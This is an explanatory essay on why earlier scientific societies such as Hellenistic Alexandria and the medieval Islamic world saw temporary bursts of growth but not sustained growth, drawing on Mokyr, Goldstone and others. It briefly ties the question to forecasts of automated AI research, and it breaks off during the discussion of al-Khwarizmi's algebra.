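# Why earlier episodes of scientific method did not start lasting economic growth, and what that implies for automated AI research

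## What has to be explained: bursts of growth and growth that lasts

Economic growth that continues from one generation to the next is about two centuries old, but science is much older. Scholars in Hellenistic Alexandria, in the medieval Islamic world and in Song China (960 to 1279) studied nature systematically, and some of them ran experiments. The Dutch Republic had leading scientists and, for a time, the highest incomes in Europe. Income per person did not keep rising in any of these places. Lasting growth began in Britain and spread from there to other countries.

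When it awarded half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) wrote that discoveries sometimes raised incomes before the Industrial Revolution, but growth "always eventually levelled off". What Britain had and earlier episodes lacked also matters for forecasting AI progress. AI systems may become able to do the work of AI developers. Progress might then become very fast, or a shortage of something else, such as computing power for experiments, might hold it back.

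Whether the earlier societies had science depends on how it is defined. A workable test of scientific method has three parts: people state explicit theories, check them against measurement or experiment, and leave the results open to criticism by others. The five societies meet this test to different degrees. Astronomers tend to do well on it, because anyone with a good instrument can check the positions derived from a theory of planetary motion. Chinese scholars kept outstanding records of the sky, but historians dispute how much explicit theory went with them. That dispute is part of the Needham question, named after Joseph Needham, who asked why modern science arose in Europe and not in China, which had long led in technology. A sceptic can always reply that a society stopped growing only because its science was too weak. The test cannot rule this out, but under it the sceptic has to say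 which of the three parts was weak.

### Efflorescence and sustained growth

In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) found spurts of growth in many premodern economies, among them medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China. He argued that economic historians had been wrong to divide history into stagnation before 1800 and growth after it. He called the premodern spurts efflorescences, periods in which population, living standards and technology rise together for some generations and then level off or fall back. Sustained growth means income per person keeps rising over many generations without returning to its old level.

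In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Goldstone (2021) describes how such a burst runs its course. It begins with a jump in productivity, for example from better farming, wind and water power, or better-run government finance. Output rises, trade expands and brings further gains, and for a while income grows faster than population. Eventually everyone who can use the new techniques has adopted them. No second jump of the same size follows, population keeps growing, and income per person stops rising. Societies usually keep their new techniques and capital, so income can stay at its higher level for several generations, which Goldstone calls a ratchet effect.

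The economist Bruno Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, instead blames war, epidemics and natural disasters, which wiped out the gains within a few generations. If he is right, these societies may only have been unlucky, whereas running out of improvements would suggest that they lacked something in the way they produced and used knowledge.

Historians also disagree on how long a burst can last. Goldstone speaks of a few decades. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes about three centuries of growth in ancient Greece after 600 BC, which raised population and consumption to levels that Greece did not reach again until the early twentieth century. Seaford, reviewing a book on the Greek case by the historian Josiah Ober, even counts the modern period as an efflorescence and wonders whether it too is temporary; two centuries of growth are too few to tell.

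Lasting growth and a single burst lead to very different incomes over a century. Income per person in Britain and Sweden has grown by around 1.5 per cent a year over the past 200 years, according to *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize committee's background paper for general readers. At that rate, income doubles in about 47 years and reaches 4.4 times its starting level after a century and nearly twenty times after two. If a society's income instead rises by 30 per cent and then stays level for the rest of the century, its growth averages 0.26 per cent a year over the hundred years.

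Growth may have been much faster than this average for part of the period. If the whole 30 per cent came in the first thirty years, income grew by almost 0.9 per cent a year during those years, and nobody living through them could have known that the rise was about to end. The growth rate in the good decades is therefore a poor way to tell an efflorescence from the start of sustained growth. The difference is whether another gain follows. According to the same background paper, England and Sweden had almost no net growth between 1300 and 1700, although the printing press and Newton's laws of motion both date from those centuries.

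Stephen Broadberry (2020), replying to Goldstone in *Dating the Great Divergence*, objects that the word "efflorescence" covers two patterns. In Italy and Spain between 1300 and 1800, periods of growth alternated with periods of shrinking and left little lasting gain. In Britain and Holland from the mid-fourteenth century, income rose, levelled off and then rose again. Broadberry argues that if Goldstone's ratchet had been the normal case, most of world history would show a rising trend, which it does not. In his view, economies began to escape stagnation when they stopped shrinking, well before they grew any faster.

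This is a fair criticism of the definition, because "level off or fall back" combines two outcomes that leave the next generation in very different positions. But bursts of growth a century or more apart, even if their gains last, still fall far short of 1.5 per cent a year, and Broadberry's point does not explain why the bursts eventually became so frequent.

### How population growth ate up the gains

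In a farming economy, land limits how much food people can produce. Suppose a valley has 1,000 people and no good land to spare, and 1 per cent more people adds only half a per cent to the harvest, because the newcomers crowd onto the same fields or break up poorer soil. A new crop raises the harvest by 30 per cent, so each person has 30 per cent more to eat. Better-fed couples marry earlier and lose fewer children, and the population grows by half a per cent a year. The harvest per person then falls by about a quarter of a per cent each year. After roughly 105 years the valley holds 1,690 people, who eat no better than their ancestors did before the new crop.

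Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus. The numbers for the valley are invented, but they show why a single improvement, however large, could not break the trap. If a new crop had doubled the harvest, population growth would have used up the gain in less than three centuries. To stay ahead of population growth for good, the farmers would have needed an endless series of improvements that raised productivity by more than a quarter of a per cent every year.

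The Black Death of the mid-fourteenth century killed around a third of Europe's people within three years. In Italy, according to Broadberry, the survivors had more land and capital each and their incomes rose, but incomes fell back to the old level as the population recovered. Spain was already thinly settled, and the loss of people broke up its trading networks, so incomes there did not rise at all. Britain and the Netherlands kept most of their gains when population growth returned. The trap, in which population growth erases income gains, was therefore a strong tendency rather than a law. The British and Dutch began to loosen it in the fifteenth century, well before the Scientific Revolution, so science cannot fully explain the escape.

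### Knowing that something works and knowing why

Goldstone also argued in his 2002 article that economies had grown before 1800, and that what was new afterwards was a combination of three things: engines powered by fossil fuels, the use of empirical science on practical problems of production, and a national culture of craftsmen and entrepreneurs who had learned basic mechanics and an experimental approach. He held that this combination developed only in Britain, between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and was unlikely to have developed anywhere else. Whether it developed only in Britain can be checked against other countries, but whether it was unlikely to develop elsewhere is much harder to test, because there is only one case of success.

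Mokyr starts instead by asking which kinds of growth can last. In his Nobel lecture, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable* (2026), he lists four sources of growth: capital accumulation, gains from trade and specialisation, better institutions, and new technology. The first three have diminishing returns, so an economy that relies on them will slow down. When two regions first open trade, both gain a good deal, but each further fall in transport costs brings a smaller gain. A country that already has good institutions has little left to fix. Technology may be an exception, though before 1800 it too had always petered out, and Mokyr's theory of useful knowledge is an attempt to explain why.

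The theory distinguishes propositional knowledge, which concerns how nature behaves and why a technique works, from prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions, recipes and designs for making something work. Alessandro Nuvolari (2026) gives the example of scurvy in *Innovation as economic history*, a critical survey of Mokyr's work. In the eighteenth century, the physician James Lind correctly recommended citrus fruit against the disease, but nobody knew about vitamin C. A ship's surgeon could follow Lind's advice, but without knowing why citrus helped, he could not work out whether boiled juice would do as well or what to give the crew when the lemons ran out.

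Most invention before the Industrial Revolution was of this sort, according to the Nobel Prize background paper. People knew that something worked but not why, while philosophers and mathematicians worked without reference to practical crafts. Inventors therefore wasted years trying to achieve perpetual motion and make gold. Not knowing why something worked also made it harder to persuade others to accept good ideas. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died if doctors washed their hands, but he could not point to the bacteria responsible. Proof that the bacteria existed might have led people to take him seriously sooner.

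On this theory, growth can continue once each kind of knowledge helps advance the other. Mokyr (2025) gives an example in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, the slides of his Nobel lecture. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, and work on pressure and vacuums led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. Inventions also led to scientific discoveries. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lens of 1830 removed the blur and false colours of earlier instruments, so biologists could finally see bacteria clearly.

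The Nobel committee states two conditions besides this feedback. A country needs skilled craftsmen and engineers who can read a design and turn it into a product that sells, and Britain had many of them. It also needs to be open to change, because people who lose out from new techniques will try to block them. According to the committee, the British Parliament helped by giving interest groups a place to bargain and making it harder for the privileged to stop a new technique outright.

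The committee's version simplifies the history. Nuvolari quotes the historian of technology Donald Cardwell, who remarked that the textile machines of the Industrial Revolution contained nothing that "would have puzzled Archimedes". Mokyr grants that seventeenth-century discoveries contributed little directly to many key inventions. His term "propositional knowledge" covers much more than science, including craft experience and even folk knowledge. His exemplar is the engineer John Smeaton, who tested scale models of waterwheels to find which design performed best, without needing to know why.

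That makes the theory easier to defend but harder to refute. Smeaton is an odd example for a theory about knowing why things work. And if careful trial and error counts, Britain differed from earlier societies only in degree, in how much useful knowledge people had and how easily they could get it. The economic historian Gregory Clark has complained that Mokyr's narrative, with its many causes, is a retreat from testable history. Nuvolari answers that the narrative supplies hypotheses that others can test with data. Both can be right, because Mokyr's three conditions are a good list of what to look for in each society but are not yet evidence that any of them was decisive.

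### Complements and substitutes

All these explanations involve the economic question of how inputs combine. If a printing shop has just enough paper to keep its ten presses busy, buying ten more presses without more paper won't let it print more books. Presses and paper are complementary inputs because each raises the value of the other, and adding more of only one soon helps little. Paper and parchment are substitutes because a printer who runs short of one can largely use the other instead. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure where with a single number, the elasticity of substitution.

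Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, takes a position near the printing-press end, though he does not use the economists' term. He argues that mechanised industry required many things, including a culture that valued innovation, rules that let inventors profit, engineers who could measure a machine's efficiency, craftsmen who could build and maintain it, affordable and disciplined labour, and an understanding of vacuums even among ordinary mechanics. Other countries had some of these, but only eighteenth-century Britain had them all, he writes, and it appears that "all had to come together at once".

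If he is right, more astronomy in Alexandria would have barely raised incomes in Egypt. If the inputs were closer to substitutes, a society with enough scientific talent could have made up for poor workshops or expensive fuel, and its failure to grow would need another explanation. The dispute over automated AI researchers is similarly about whether plentiful research labour can make up for computing power that may remain scarce.

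In the same article, Goldstone warns against the common mistake of starting from the known outcome, finding an earlier difference and telling a story that connects the two. Eric Jones, for instance, once credited Europe's success to mountains and seas that kept it divided into competing states. Goldstone observes that if China had industrialised first, scholars could just as easily have credited its internal peace, low taxes and large unified market. The same objection applies to his own list, because anything that Britain had in 1750 and its rivals lacked could be added to it, and a single success cannot show which items were necessary. Failures are more informative, because if a society had a given input and still did not keep growing, that input was not enough by itself.

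### Estimating income for centuries without statistics

All of this rests on figures that historians have had to estimate, because no government collected them at the time. They use two main methods. One is to estimate harvests from estate records, manufactures from tax and customs records, and services from the size of towns and the number of people in each trade, then add up this output at fixed prices. The other is to divide a labourer's wages by the cost of a bare subsistence basket, which gives a welfare ratio.

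Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), a rough measure of innovation, is the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in labour, capital and land. Suppose output grows by 0.8 per cent a year. Labour grows by 0.6 per cent and earns half of all income, so it accounts for 0.3 points. Capital grows by 0.5 per cent and earns a fifth, so it accounts for another 0.1. Land does not grow. The remaining 0.4 points are TFP growth. But if people also worked more days each year, so that labour really grew by 0.9 per cent, TFP growth would be only 0.25 points. Because TFP growth is a remainder, errors in any of the other figures affect it, and days worked are among the things that historians know least about.

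Goldstone doubts the standard figures for British farming and assumes that farm output per person fell by a quarter between 1750 and 1800. Broadberry calculates that such a fall would reduce the growth of British income per person over those years from 0.39 to 0.20 per cent a year. He adds that even the lower rate counts as modern growth by the usual definition, because population was also rising quickly.

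A lower growth rate also implies that Britain was richer earlier, because Broadberry and his colleagues fix the level of British income relative to China's in 1840 and work backwards. If British income was 100 in 1840 and had grown by 0.4 per cent a year for a century, it would have been 67 in 1740; at 0.2 per cent, it would have been 82. This is awkward for Goldstone, who argues that the Great Divergence, the opening of a large income gap between north-western Europe and Asia, came late.

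Comparisons across continents are even less reliable. Bozhong Li and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that income per person in the 1820s was 86 per cent higher in the Netherlands than in a commercial district of the Yangzi delta, China's richest region. Goldstone points out that the district's cotton trade was then in collapse. After correcting for this, he puts the gap at perhaps 20 or 30 per cent. Broadberry takes the ratio of income per person in the delta to that in China as a whole in the 1820s and applies it to earlier centuries. If the 1820s were abnormal, the error may affect the whole series for the delta.

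Wage comparisons between England and the lower Yangzi depend just as much on which part of England is used. In figures from Robert Allen and colleagues that Goldstone reproduces for 1650 to 1699, labourers in London earned 3.49 times subsistence, well above the 2.17 times earned in the lower Yangzi, while those in southern English towns earned slightly less than in the Yangzi, at 2.03 times.

The evidence for the ancient world is even thinner. The Hoover Institution essay calls its Greek estimates of population and consumption "very rough", but says the trend is not in doubt. It is reasonable to treat most of these numbers the same way. A rise of 30 per cent over a century would be a sizeable efflorescence, but it is no larger than the corrections that specialists still argue about. Growth of 1.5 per cent a year for a century multiplies income more than fourfold, a change too large for any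 plausible correction to hide or produce.

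## Hellenistic science, about 300 BC to AD 100

The earliest of the five societies is the Greek-speaking world after Alexander the Great, in the period historians call Hellenistic. When Alexander died in 323 BC, his generals divided his empire. The Ptolemies, the dynasty that took Egypt, paid scholars to live and work in Alexandria, where the library tried to collect every Greek book. Scholars also did scientific work outside Alexandria, including Archimedes in Syracuse, in Sicily, and the astronomer Hipparchus on Rhodes.

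Archimedes, who died in 212 BC, came closest to modern physics. In statics, the study of forces in balance, he began with simple assumptions, such as that equal weights balance when they are at equal distances from a pivot. From these he proved the law of the lever, by which a 10-kilogram weight one metre from the pivot balances a 2-kilogram weight five metres away on the other side. In hydrostatics, he proved that a fluid pushes up on a submerged body with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. Anyone with a beam, some weights and a tub of water can check both results.

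Eratosthenes, who ran the library at Alexandria, measured the Earth's circumference. At noon on the summer solstice the sun stood directly overhead at Syene, in southern Egypt, while at Alexandria it stood a fiftieth of a full circle away from the vertical. If the sun's rays are parallel, the distance between the two cities is a fiftieth of the Earth's circumference. Eratosthenes took that distance to be 5,000 stades, which gave a circumference of 250,000 stades. Historians disagree about the length of his stade, so his error may have been less than 2 per cent or about 16 per cent.

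Herophilus, a physician in Alexandria, dissected human bodies, traced the nerves to the brain and timed his patients' pulses with a water clock. The engineer Ctesibius built pumps with pistons and valves. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, he also wrote the first treatises on compressed air. The Antikythera mechanism, found in a Greek shipwreck in 1901, is a bronze device with about thirty surviving gears. Its maker turned astronomical theory into accurate metalwork, so that turning a handle moved pointers to show the positions of the sun and moon and the dates of likely eclipses.

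This work does well on two parts of the test of method, explicit theories and checks against measurement, and some of it was experimental. The classicist Paul Keyser, in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*, describes a hollow metal sphere with a bronze tube soldered to it, which the philosopher Straton used in the early third century BC. Blowing into the tube showed that air can be compressed, because the air rushed back out. Sucking on the tube produced a partial vacuum, and air then rushed in. Openness to criticism is harder to judge. Scholars did attack Aristotle's physics, but there were few of them, and most of their correspondence is lost.

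### Russo's lost revolution

The physicist Lucio Russo makes the boldest claim for these scholars in *The Forgotten Revolution* (2003), arguing that science in the full modern sense began around 300 BC, flourished for about 150 years and then died out. In his account, Roman writers had the books but could not understand them, and Renaissance scientists made their breakthroughs largely by recovering what the Greeks had known.

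Russo defines science strictly in *The Forgotten Revolution*. According to Samuel Kutler's (2004) review, the definition requires a science to make statements about theoretical entities, such as points and lines, rather than actual objects, to derive its results by rigorous deduction, and to have rules that connect the theory to things people can observe. Archimedes' statics fits this definition very well. But the definition does not require that other people be able to criticise the results, and it includes pure mathematics. *Praising Alexandrians to excess*, a review in Physics World, considers it too loose to count pure mathematics as science.

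Both reviewers object mainly to Russo's claims that go beyond the surviving texts. Kutler complains that Russo supposes a lost text existed wherever he has none to support him. For example, Herophilus' writings are lost, yet Russo reconstructs a science of dreams from later reports of them. Russo also credits the Alexandrians with a developed sun-centred astronomy and most of the ingredients of a theory of gravity. Physics World's reviewer accepts that Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the sun, but finds the rest far-fetched. He would also have expected archaeologists to find more machines if Hellenistic engineering had been as advanced as Russo believes.

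Several of Archimedes' treatises survive, including those on balance and on floating bodies, so the reviewer overcorrects when he writes that Euclid is the only one of Russo's leading figures whose work survives in any major form. Straton's sphere is a small counterexample to the reviewer's claim that nothing survives from the Greeks like Galileo's descriptions of his experiments, which let anyone repeat them.

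The surviving texts support a modest version of Russo's thesis, that a few Hellenistic scholars did excellent mathematical science, some of it with experiments. His larger version depends on lost books. The modest version already makes it hard to blame weak science for the Greeks' failure to sustain economic growth. If the larger version is also right, the Greeks had even more science than those texts show, and weak science is an even less likely explanation.

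### Hero's steam-driven sphere

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a sphere that steam could turn. Many later writers have treated it as proof that the ancients nearly had an industrial revolution. Bennet Woodcroft, who edited the 1851 English translation of Hero's *Pneumatics*, was then writing a history of the steam engine and had found many of the engine's basic parts in Hero's book.

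In Hero's design, a fire heats a sealed cauldron of water. A bent tube carries steam from the cauldron's lid into a hollow sphere and also serves as one of the two pivots on which the sphere turns. Two short pipes stick out from opposite sides of the sphere, bent at right angles in opposite directions. As steam rushes out of each pipe, it pushes the pipe backwards, much as escaping air drives a balloon across a room. Because the pipes point in opposite directions, both pushes turn the sphere the same way.

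Hero's steam engine turns very fast but with very little force. In *Hero's steam engine*, A. Evan Lewis describes a working replica that reached 5,400 revolutions a minute without a load. An appendix, *Calculation of the power required to lift a weight*, reports that the replica lifted 300 grams by half a metre in 15 seconds through a gearbox. That took a tenth of a watt, while the boiler took in about 780 watts of heat, so the machine turned roughly 0.01 per cent of the heat into work. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts. To match him, an engine as inefficient as the replica would need some 140 kilograms of firewood an hour, even if all the heat of the fire went into the water.

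A larger and better-made sphere would be more efficient. Lewis calculates a theoretical efficiency of 1.5 per cent, but he leaves out the heat needed to turn boiling water into steam, which is several times the heat needed to bring it to the boil. Including that heat lowers the figure to about a quarter of a per cent. Matching one labourer's work would still take seven or eight kilograms of wood an hour, which someone would have to cut and carry.

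Much of the loss comes from the jets. Even at top speed, the replica's pipes moved at only about an eleventh of the speed of the steam, so most of the steam's energy escaped into the air. The joint where steam enters the sphere is another weakness, because it rubs if it is tight and leaks if it is loose. Lewis spent a long time trying to balance the two. Keyser adds that a sphere is a poor flywheel, is harder to make than a cylinder and has no convenient place to attach gears.

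Keyser concludes that Hero was too good an engineer to have made so many mistakes, and that he never meant to build an engine. Keyser thinks the sphere was an experiment to refute Aristotle's argument that nothing can move itself without pushing against something outside it that stays still. For instance, a man sitting in a boat cannot drive it by blowing at the sail. Hero's sphere turns without such outside support.

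This is ingenious, but Hero never states such a purpose, and one passage counts against it. Hero compares the sphere to an earlier device in which hot air turns a group of dancing figures inside an altar. In the translation that Lewis quotes, he says the figures turn because the air escapes, "meeting with resistance from the sides of the altar". If Hero thought that escaping air had to push against something, he had not refuted Aristotle. Keyser's engineering argument, that the sphere was not a nearly finished engine that the ancients failed to notice, holds up better than his account of Hero's motives.

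A useful engine would have worked differently. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder under a piston, cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down. Hellenistic engineers already made pistons and cylinders for pumps, though only on a small scale. Bret Devereaux points out in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* that European gunfounders had spent three centuries learning to make strong metal cylinders, because a cannon is a cylinder closed at one end. The Romans would have had to invent new methods or cast every part in expensive bronze.

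They also lacked the idea that air has weight and presses on everything. Straton knew that air could be compressed and thinned, but nobody before Torricelli in 1643 had shown how hard the atmosphere pushes. If there is a perfect vacuum beneath a piston half a metre across, the atmosphere pushes it down with enough force to lift about two tonnes. An engineer who did not know this had little reason to build a large cylinder and cool the steam inside it.

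Finally, an engine this wasteful could only pay where fuel cost almost nothing, which in practice meant at a coal mine. According to Miko Flohr's *Innovation and invention* (2021), the Romans drained flooded mines with water-lifting wheels at Rio Tinto in Spain and with Archimedean screws elsewhere. But these were metal mines, so the owners would have had to haul in fuel, and muscle power was cheaper.

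### Greek and Roman living standards

The best case for strong growth in the ancient Mediterranean concerns an earlier period, from 800 to 300 BC. Josiah Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates that consumption per person in the Greek world roughly doubled over those centuries, while the population grew at least tenfold. He infers this from house sizes, the number of walled cities, skeletal evidence of diet, and similar remains. He estimates that by about 350 to 300 BC nearly a third of Greeks lived in towns of 5,000 people or more, a share that England and Wales reached only around 1800. An Athenian worker's daily wage bought 13 to 16 litres of wheat, about four times what he needed to survive and close to what Dutch labourers earned between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries.

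This efflorescence was long but slow. Doubling over five centuries is about 0.15 per cent a year, a tenth of the modern British rate. Ober's figures also describe Greek cities, especially Athens, so we can learn little from them about the Egyptian farmers who fed Alexandria.

Incomes in Greece peaked before Archimedes, Eratosthenes and Ctesibius did their work, so their science cannot have caused the rise. Ober gives technology a minor role. He attributes the rise to about a thousand competing city-states, many of them governed by their own citizens, that protected property, shared trading standards and copied each other's successful rules. He grants that the evidence is too patchy to prove the cause.

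His account of the decline is less convincing. He sees no sign that population had outgrown the food supply, since Greek cities could import grain. He instead blames the loss of self-government, above all under Roman emperors who taxed the cities to pay for armies and the capital. But by his own account, archaeologists date the decline in mainland Greece to as early as the third century BC, when many cities still ran their own affairs under Macedonian kings. Heavy Roman government came centuries later, so it may explain why Greece did not recover, but not why the decline began.

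Rome had a smaller burst of growth, at about half the Greek rate by Ober's estimate. Devereaux mentions estimates of a 25 per cent rise in production, which he calls very speculative. If that refers to output per person between 100 BC and AD 200, it comes to about 0.07 per cent a year, which is consistent with Ober's estimate. Devereaux attributes the gain to peace, a shared currency and safer shipping, which let regions specialise in what they produced best.

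Scott Ortman and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Thinking about the Roman Empire* (2024), found that three archaeological measures of economic activity in Roman Britain rose more than proportionally with settlement size. People in larger towns were apparently more productive. Such gains end when towns stop growing and reverse when towns shrink.

### Slavery, status and watermills

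The best-known explanation for why ancient growth did not last is that people with money cared too little about productivity. In *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World*, Moses Finley (1965) argued that ancient societies could respond to a growing population only by sending people away or by bringing in booty and tribute from conquests. He took this as proof that they could not raise productivity by much. According to *Innovation and Society in the Roman World* (Flohr 2016), Finley blamed plentiful cheap labour, much of it unfree, and landowners who did not try to get the highest return from their money.

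Finley drew on two Roman anecdotes. In one, an inventor brought unbreakable glass to the emperor Tiberius, who had him killed because the glass might lower the value of gold. In the other, a man offered Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns, and the emperor rewarded him but did not use the device, because he wanted to keep poor labourers in work. Flohr replies that both inventors expected a reward, which makes sense only if emperors usually gave one, and that the stories were worth telling because they ended unexpectedly. Flohr's reading is fair, but two anecdotes are weak evidence for either side.

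The argument from slavery is flawed because an owner has to buy and feed slaves, so he gains from a machine that lets one do the work of five. Keyser gives the example of the American South, where slaveholders readily adopted the cotton gin. *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts* (2008) goes further and argues that slavery spread techniques, because it moved skilled people across borders and some of them worked hard in the hope of freedom. This does not rule out a subtler version of Finley's case, in which the ancient economy was stuck in an equilibrium built around slavery. Mark Koyama takes up this idea in *The End of the Past*, a review of Aldo Schiavone's book. Slavery could then have discouraged growth without making any single machine unprofitable, but this is much harder to test.

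The strongest evidence against Finley comes from archaeology. Historians long believed that the ancients knew the watermill but hardly used it, and John Munro's *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy* (2002) still placed its widespread use no earlier than the fourth or fifth century AD. But Örjan Wikander had shown in 1984 that this impression came from the kinds of text that survive, as Andrew Wilson recounts in *The uptake of mechanical technology in the ancient world*. Poets and philosophers rarely mention mills, and the monastic charters and legal codes that do mention them become common only in late antiquity.

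Since then, archaeologists have tripled the number of known sites, with a clear peak in the second and third centuries AD. Wilson does not think the peak appears because Roman mills were built in stone and survived better, because many Roman mills in northern Europe were wooden and rivers have had longer to wash away older mills.

Wilson's *Machines, power and the ancient economy* (2002) extends the case to mining, where the Romans used torrents of water to strip away soil and expose ore. He argues that such machinery raised the potential for growth per person, and that the end of large-scale hydraulic mining in the third century may have hurt the whole economy. Kevin Greene had already criticized Finley's article at length in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000), largely using archaeological finds that Finley had not known about.

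These finds refute the claim that the ancients ignored useful machines, but they do not show that the machines made incomes rise for long. According to Flohr, the historian Walter Scheidel objects that the Romans mostly spread Hellenistic techniques and invented too little themselves to sustain growth. The dates partly support this, since the earliest written evidence for watermills is from the third century BC, about four hundred years before the peak in known sites.

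A mill also saves labour on only one task. Suppose grinding grain took a tenth of all working time. Mills that needed no workers would then give a one-time increase in output of a ninth. According to Devereaux, the bottlenecks were farming, which limited the supply of grain, and spinning, which took at least 80 per cent of the labour needed to turn fibre into cloth. Roman spinners still used hand-held spindles, and Flohr finds that neither spinning nor weaving changed fundamentally in antiquity.

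### Coal, patrons and copyists

Devereaux argues that the Romans lacked nearly everything that made steam power worthwhile in Britain. They burned mostly wood, so they had no deep coal mines that needed pumps. They had no spinning machines for an engine to drive, and their looms could not have used the extra thread such machines would have made. He thinks the Industrial Revolution depended on an unlikely combination of circumstances that may have been possible only in Britain.

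This explains very well why there was no Roman steam engine, but it explains less well why growth stopped. As Devereaux himself notes, British manufacturers first powered their spinning machines with water. The Romans had water power too, so they could have mechanised spinning without burning coal, but they had no spinning machine.

The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, therefore argues for a longer and less specific list of missing conditions. Inventors could not skip the spinning wheel and go straight to a machine that spins many threads, and Rome might have industrialised within some centuries if it had not collapsed. Keyser similarly thinks that ideas take a long time to develop. Nobody can test what Rome would have done with more time, but Hellenistic and Roman engineers had about five centuries between Ctesibius and the crisis of the third century AD, and the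 known inventions do not come faster towards the end.

Dependence on rulers may have made the science fragile. Dionysius I of Syracuse sponsored the invention of the catapult in 399 BC, and the Ptolemies paid for much of Alexandria's research. In 145 BC Ptolemy VIII turned against the city's scholars, and many of them fled. Rulers also preferred to fund war and display rather than ways to make cloth or grain cheaper. Yet Hipparchus worked on Rhodes, and Hero was active in Alexandria two centuries after the purge. Useful techniques could also spread without royal help. Craftsmen in the Levant, who seem to have owed nothing to the scholars, discovered how to blow glass in the first century BC. Within about a hundred years, Flohr writes, ordinary households in Pompeii owned glass vessels.

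Scribes copied every book by hand, so copies were few and works were easily lost. Kutler suggests there were too few scientists to form a critical mass, so science could die out when a few of them had no successors. Much of what survived reached us through Byzantine copies and Arabic translations.

But Rome's libraries had overtaken Alexandria's by AD 14, according to Flohr, and the Senate had even ordered a Latin translation of a Carthaginian farming manual. He also finds that most of the knowledge in those libraries had little or no practical use, and that scholars wrote mainly for the elite. Hand-copying therefore explains much of the disappearance of Hellenistic science, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of growth while the books were still available, since few of their readers worked in a mill or at a loom.

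## The medieval Islamic world, 800 to 1500

By 750, Arab armies had conquered territory from Spain to what is now Pakistan. That year a revolution brought the Abbasid dynasty to power, and the Abbasids soon built a new capital at Baghdad. Over the next two centuries, translators put a large part of the surviving Greek literature on mathematics, astronomy and medicine into Arabic. Yousefi's *Secular Sciences and the Question of “Decline”* (2008) reports that they had begun with Persian and Indian books, and that nearly all the early translators and their patrons belonged to minority groups.

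The patrons had mixed motives. Caliphs wanted astrologers. Yousefi retells the historian al-Mas'udi's story that the caliph al-Hadi planned to remove his brother Harun from the succession. An adviser told Harun to go away hunting for a while, because al-Hadi's horoscope showed that the caliph would soon die. The economist Eric Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, puts more weight on the officials who ran the empire. Algebra and trigonometry made their work easier, and knowing science helped them win posts. They also hoped that a taste for rational argument would weaken the conservative religious leaders who competed with the state for authority.

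### Ibn al-Haytham's lamps

The best experimental work came from al-Hasan Ibn al-Haytham, who was born in Basra around 965 and did most of his research in Egypt. When he wrote his *Optics*, probably in the 1020s or 1030s, scholars were divided between two incompatible theories of sight. Mathematicians in the tradition of Euclid thought the eye sends out rays that touch the object. Followers of Aristotle thought something travels from the object to the eye.

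Ibn al-Haytham began with arguments against the mathematicians' theory that we see by rays leaving the eye. If the rays were material, he reasoned, then whenever someone looked up at the stars, a body would have to stream out of his eyes and fill all the space up to the sky, without the eyes losing anything. If the rays were not material, they could not sense what they touched. And if the air already carried something from the object to the eye, the rays were unnecessary.

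His own theory was that every point on a lit object sends out light in all directions, and that we see the object when some of this light enters the eye. That raised a problem. Light from countless points has to cross in front of the eye, and if it mixed there, we would see only a blur. So he needed to find out whether beams of light affect each other when they cross. Steffens, in *Ibn al-Haytham*, a popular biography, describes the test:

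1. The experimenter sets several lamps at different places, all facing one small opening into a dark room. Every beam has to pass through the same opening.
2. Separate patches of light appear on the wall inside, each in a straight line with its lamp and the opening.
3. The experimenter covers one lamp and leaves everything else as it was. Only the patch opposite that lamp disappears.
4. He uncovers the lamp and the patch returns. He does the same with each of the other lamps.

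If the beams had mixed at the opening, covering one lamp would have changed the light everywhere on the wall. Ibn al-Haytham repeated the test at night with more lamps and a two-panelled door, and got the same result. Hogendijk and Sabra (2024), in *Ibn al-Haytham (d. ca. 432/1040) on Vision*, think there is little doubt that he really performed his experiments, because he describes them in such detail.

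He also gave his readers the general advice to proceed by "criticizing premises and exercising caution in regard to conclusions", and later scholars treated his own work that way. Around 1300, the Persian scholar Kamal al-Din al-Farisi filled a large glass sphere with water to model a raindrop, put it in a dark room and let in narrow beams of light. El-Bizri (2018) describes in *Arabic classical traditions in the history of the exact sciences* how al-Farisi followed the light as it bent on entering the sphere, reflected inside it and bent again on leaving. Al-Farisi gave the first correct explanation of the rainbow and corrected Ibn al-Haytham's view of colour. Theodoric of Freiburg, who worked from a Latin translation of Ibn al-Haytham's book, reached a similar result at about the same time.

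This research included explicit theory, experiment and criticism by others, so it passes every part of the test of scientific method. Its weakness was that it progressed slowly. Al-Farisi's revision of the *Optics* came about 270 years after the original. Hogendijk and Sabra blame the book's slow start on its later parts, whose geometrical arguments they call "unbearably lengthy".

### Algebra, planets and trick fountains

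Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi wrote his *Algebra* in Baghdad in the early ninth century for people who had to divide inheritances, settle lawsuits, trade or measure land. He taught general procedures. In one example, he finds a number whose square, added to ten times the number, makes 39. He halves the ten to get 5, squares that to get 25, and adds 39 to get 64. He then takes the square root, 8, and subtracts the 5. The number is 3, and the same steps solve every problem of that form.

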